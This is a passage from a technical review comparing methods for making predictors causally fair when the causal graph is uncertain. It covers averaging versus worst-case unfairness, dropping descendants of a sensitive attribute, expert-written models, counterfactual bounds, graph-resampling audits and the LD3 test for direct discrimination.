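Russell and colleagues reject a different kind of averaging, in which one finds the best fair predictor for each causal model and averages the predictions, because the result may be unfair in every model. In the employer's example, the fair scores have bonuses of 0 and 0.2, and their average, a bonus of 0.1, has a gap of 0.1 under both graphs. That bonus also minimises the maximum gap, so being unfair in every model is not always a reason to avoid the average. Russell and colleagues add that regulations may require a developer to limit the worst violation across all viable models. They do see a use for averaging unfairness when there are very many models, each with a probability, for example when the graph is known but its parameters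 are not.

Zuo and colleagues tested their average on four simulated cases with two, two, four and nine possible MPDAGs. At equal levels of unfairness, predictors trained with it were not necessarily less accurate than those trained with the true MPDAG. Zuo and colleagues suggest this may be because the two kinds of training penalise different measures, which also makes the comparison hard to interpret. They did not compare the average with the maximum.

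Averaging unfairness over the possible graphs seems best for choosing between predictors internally, when someone can defend the probabilities assigned to those graphs. Anyone who publishes the average should also publish the maximum.

### Dropping features that A may affect

A predictor that uses only features A cannot affect is fair without any penalty. Zuo, Wei and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), apply this idea to a CPDAG or MPDAG by sorting the features into three types:

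- definite descendants, which A affects in every graph of the class
- definite non-descendants, which A affects in none
- possible descendants, which A affects in some graphs but not others.

To classify a feature, the algorithm looks for paths without shortcuts that could carry an effect from A to the feature. If there are none, the feature is a definite non-descendant of A. Otherwise, the algorithm checks the variables next to A on those paths. The feature is a definite descendant if A already has an arrow to one of these variables, or if two of them are not adjacent to each other. If neither condition holds, it is a possible descendant.

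The condition about non-adjacent variables is less obvious than the others. Suppose disability has undirected edges to occupation and exercise, which are not adjacent to each other, and both affect blood pressure. Occupation and exercise cannot both cause disability, because they are not adjacent. Disability must therefore affect at least one of them, and through it blood pressure. Blood pressure is therefore a definite descendant of disability, even though occupation and exercise are only possible ones.

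The strict version of the method uses only definite non-descendants. The relaxed version adds possible descendants, which makes predictions more accurate but gives up the guarantee. If the data contain only disability (A) and qualifications (Z), qualifications are a possible descendant of disability. The strict version drops them, so everyone gets the same score. The relaxed version keeps them and has a gap of 0.2 if disability affects qualifications.

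The 2022 paper tested both versions on 100 random linear graphs of each size. It measured unfairness as the average absolute difference between a person's prediction and the one they would have received with another value of A.

| Features used | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 40 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.621 | 0.288 | 0.600 | 0.095 |
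| All except A | 0.637 | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.075 |
| Relaxed version | 1.031 | 0.023 | 0.755 | 0.009 |
| True non-descendants | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 | 0 |
| Strict version | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |

Most of the strict version's lost accuracy comes from dropping true descendants, not from uncertainty about the graph. With 10 variables, dropping the true descendants with full knowledge of the graph raises the error by 0.444, and the strict version raises it by 0.516. The relaxed version looks like a good compromise here, with about a tenth of the unfairness of dropping A alone. But the experiment derived each class from the true graph and then added correct background knowledge, so the relaxed version may have wrongly kept few features. The strict version's zero unfairness also depends on having the right class.

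Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing in the data can cause A, every feature is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. If a path without shortcuts from A to a feature W could carry an effect, its first edge points away from A. The next edge must also point onwards, because pointing back would create a new v-structure, and the same applies to every later edge. The path is therefore a chain of arrows from A to W in every graph of the class, so the analyst can select the same features as someone who knew the true graph.

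Dropping the features that A affects is more useful when there are few of them. In data on the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute, only four features were descendants of sex: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Dropping sex and these four features reduced unfairness from 0.761 to zero and raised the error from 3.490 to 3.509, or about 0.5%. In the credit data that Zuo and colleagues used in 2024, every other feature is a descendant of age, so the method leaves no features to predict with.

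The same authors accept that a predictor could use descendants and still be fair if their effects cancelled out. However, finding such a predictor for individuals requires equations that generally cannot be tested with data.

Unlike all the methods that adjust, dropping features is unaffected by hidden common causes, provided the features kept really are non-descendants of A. Intervening on A cannot change those features, even if they are associated with it. The method also requires no propensities. It is a good choice when exact fairness is required and dates or other firm knowledge establish that enough useful features came before A. Dropping only the definite descendants is much weaker, and Chikahara found that predictors built this way remained unfair.

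### Causal models written by hand

Russell and colleagues start from causal models that experts propose. For each person and each model, they compute the features the person would have had with another value of A. A predictor passes if its prediction changes by at most ε. When a model does not determine those features exactly, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

In training, Russell and colleagues penalize the amounts by which predictions change beyond ε, summed over all the models. They then choose the smallest penalty weight at which the change stays within ε for 95% of people in every model, so the final check is a worst case over models.

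The tolerance makes this sum more useful than a plain average. For the employer's average gaps with ε = 0.1, the total excess is |α − 0.1| for bonuses α between 0 and 0.2, which is zero only at α = 0.1. Without a tolerance, the sum would be 0.2 for every bonus in that range.

A handwritten list of causal models can include disagreements that no CPDAG represents. In one of the two models for the law school data, college grades and admission test scores were effects of race plus independent noise. The other model added an unrecorded factor, knowledge, that influenced both of these and law school grades. Separate models can also represent disagreement among experts about which causal paths are unfair. Once trained, the predictor can score a new person without a causal model.

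A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method still requires a finite list of candidate models and does not explain how to obtain one. The models must also include equations, whereas finding adjustment sets requires only the graph. The method is most useful when experts have a few specific, well-developed theories, especially ones that involve hidden causes. If the experts don't know which way some arrows run, a learned class gives a more systematic list.

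### Counterfactual fairness with a learned graph

Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to particular people, so an uncertain graph causes more trouble. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026), Su, Tan and colleagues consider people who share certain known features, called the context. If A cannot affect any of these features, the data identify the counterfactual predictions for these people. If A might affect some of them, the predictions depend on which ones would have changed had A been different.

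Su and colleagues therefore go through all 2^k subsets of the k possible descendants in the context. For each subset, they let its features and the definite descendants respond to the change in A and hold the other features fixed. The highest and lowest results are the bounds.

To find the descendants, the method learns only the part of the graph next to A and then tests each remaining feature. It relies on the fact that a non-descendant is independent of A once A's parents are held fixed:

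1. If the feature is independent of A given A's definite parents, it is a definite non-descendant.
2. Otherwise, the method adds A's undirected neighbours to the variables it holds fixed, first all of them together and then each largest group of mutually adjacent ones. If the feature still depends on A with all of them fixed, or with every one of the groups fixed in turn, it is a definite descendant.
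3. Any other feature is a possible descendant.

The number of tests is at most the number of variables times two more than the number of groups.

The adjustment set determines how to estimate an effect of A from the data, while the descendant set determines which of a person's features would change if A changed. The two are closely related because each possible parent set of A allows only one descendant set. Once every edge at A has a direction, the argument for attributes without causes applies again, and it is certain whether each feature is a descendant of A.

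In the earlier example with occupation, qualifications and exercise, the five possible parent sets give five different descendant sets. All three features are possible descendants, so Su and colleagues' rule would try eight subsets, including three that no graph allows. One of those is the empty set, which would require all three features to cause disability. The extra subsets can make the bounds wider than necessary. The published formula for the bounds can also widen them, because it picks the worst subset separately for each combination of features, although only one graph is true for everybody.

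Even with a known graph, counterfactual fairness requires information about individuals that adjustment does not. Suppose disability affects qualifications, so that 40% of disabled applicants are qualified but 80% of them would be if nobody were disabled. Then at least two thirds of the unqualified 60% would have been qualified, and possibly all of them. For the score without a bonus, the average loss among these unqualified applicants is between 0.33 and 0.5, while the gap for disabled applicants as a whole is exactly 0.2. The distribution of the data cannot narrow the range for unqualified applicants, and varying the descendant set does not account for it.

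After computing the bounds, Su and colleagues adjust an existing classifier by changing some of its decisions at random. They choose the probabilities of these changes to minimise errors while keeping the bounds within a tolerance, set at 0.05 by default. In one simulated dataset, the bounds contained the true effect for all four groups examined, but they were 0.26 to 0.30 wide and included zero for three of the groups.

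The table gives accuracy and then counterfactual unfairness on simulated data:

| Method | 10 variables | 20 variables | 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.842 / 0.102 | 0.857 / 0.211 | 0.816 / 0.152 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.808 / 0.052 | 0.795 / 0.057 | 0.748 / 0.070 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.835 / 0.082 | 0.836 / 0.166 | 0.785 / 0.143 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.835 / 0.053 | 0.835 / 0.044 | 0.787 / 0.059 |

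Su and colleagues' method was about as accurate as Li and colleagues' method, which uses the worst case over adjustment sets. It was also much fairer by this measure, partly because Li and colleagues' method aims at interventional fairness instead. But with 10 and 40 variables, Su and colleagues' method exceeded its tolerance of 0.05 on average, so constraining the worst case did not always keep the true effects within the tolerance.

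The results on real data are harder to trust. Su and colleagues drew the "true" graph at random from the learned class, and a predictor that uses only definite non-descendants should have zero unfairness in any such graph, but they report an unfairness of 0.188 for it on COMPAS. Either the experiment used different graphs for selecting features and for measuring unfairness, or the measurement has some other problem.

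Their method suits a developer who is responsible for fairness to specific subgroups and can accept some randomness in decisions. An employer might find it hard to tell an applicant that a random draw changed the result.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, audit predictors instead of training them. They resample the data many times, learn a CPDAG from each sample and list every DAG in its equivalence class. For each DAG, they fit equations, compute every test person's counterfactual features and count how many of the predictor's decisions would switch. They report the average switch rate and the range that contains the rates for 95% of the graphs.

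The procedure also measures how much the graphs disagree. If an edge appears in a share p of them, its entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the graphs agree and 1 when half of them have the edge. An edge in 90% of the graphs scores 0.47. Averaging over all the edges gives one figure for the whole collection, and a second figure covers only A and its descendants.

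Background knowledge can reverse an audit's conclusion. In a simulation with three features, an audit of a logistic regression without background knowledge gave an average switch rate of 21% for people with unfavourable decisions, with a range from 0 to 60%. Specifying that A comes before the other features changed the average to 58%, with a range from 50% to 67%. Forbidding an arrow from A to one of the features changed it to 0.4%, with a range from 0 to 7%. The last two ranges are fairly narrow and do not overlap, so a narrow range shows only that the graphs allowed by the analyst's assumption give similar rates. The original 21% was probably an average over some graphs with rates near 60% and others with rates near zero, and so not close to the rate for any of them.

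On COMPAS, with race, age and sex placed before the other features, 39% (range 37% to 42%) of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend by a logistic regression would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

The 95% range can leave out a rare graph that is the true one, so it is not a worst case. It also gives more weight to samples whose classes have many members, the same problem that equal weights have. Listing every DAG becomes impractical with many variables, and Valério and colleagues assume no hidden causes. The procedure is most useful for showing a client or regulator which assumptions the verdict depends on. The same calculations would give the maximum switch rate, which an auditor could report alongside the range.

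### Testing only for direct discrimination

In *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2025), Maasch, Gan and colleagues test only whether A is a direct cause of an outcome, so they don't have to learn most of the graph. Their method, LD3, uses independence tests to discard features that cannot be direct causes of the outcome and to identify those that are. It then tests whether A is still associated with the outcome when the direct causes related to A are held fixed. If so, A is a direct cause. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features.

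LD3 assumes that the outcome affects none of the recorded features and that the data include all of the outcome's direct causes. Other variables can be hidden. LD3 can be used without knowing which features A affects, so the direction of the edge between disability and qualifications doesn't matter.

This makes the question much narrower than interventional fairness. The employer's score without a bonus passes even if disability lowers qualifications and the gap is 0.2. Developers who can see whether their model uses A also do not need LD3. It is more useful to outsiders examining a vendor's secret formula or human decisions, and to anyone who regards all the indirect paths as admissible.

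The method also provides features to adjust for when estimating the size of the direct effect. Maasch and colleagues average this effect over the values of the features that carry indirect effects. They warn that an average of zero does not rule out direct discrimination, because effects at different values can cancel out.

In COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants, LD3 identified race as a direct cause of the risk score at all three significance thresholds tested, but race had no significant direct effect on whether people reoffended within two years. The first result could arise even if the score does not use race, because the effect of an input that is associated with race but missing from the public data would look like a direct effect of race.

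In records of more than 43,000 adults waiting for a liver transplant in the United States, sex appeared as a direct cause of receiving a liver. The PC algorithm also identified sex as a direct cause, but it took at least 2,295 times as long, and its graphs included arrows from weight and height to sex. Here, too, the result depends on the data including every direct cause of receiving a liver.

### The rules compared

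| Rule | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over adjustment sets | The list has coverage and no propensity is zero | The true unfairness is no higher | Accuracy, if the sets disagree |
| Average over graphs | The probabilities of the graphs are defensible | Expected unfairness only | The true graph may be far worse than the average |
| Definite non-descendants only | The features really are non-descendants | Zero unfairness | Usually a large loss of accuracy |
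| Possible descendants too | Few of them are true descendants | None | Unfairness from wrongly kept features |
| Models written by hand | The true model and its equations are on the list | Approximate fairness for most people | Expert work and accuracy |
| Bounds over descendant sets | The graph near A and the model of A's effects are right | Limits on unfairness to subgroups | Wide bounds and random decisions |
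| Resampled graphs | No hidden causes, correct background knowledge | None, only a range across graphs | Many graphs to fit, and no training method |
| LD3 | The data include every direct cause of the outcome | Detects a direct effect, given enough data | Indirect effects go unexamined |
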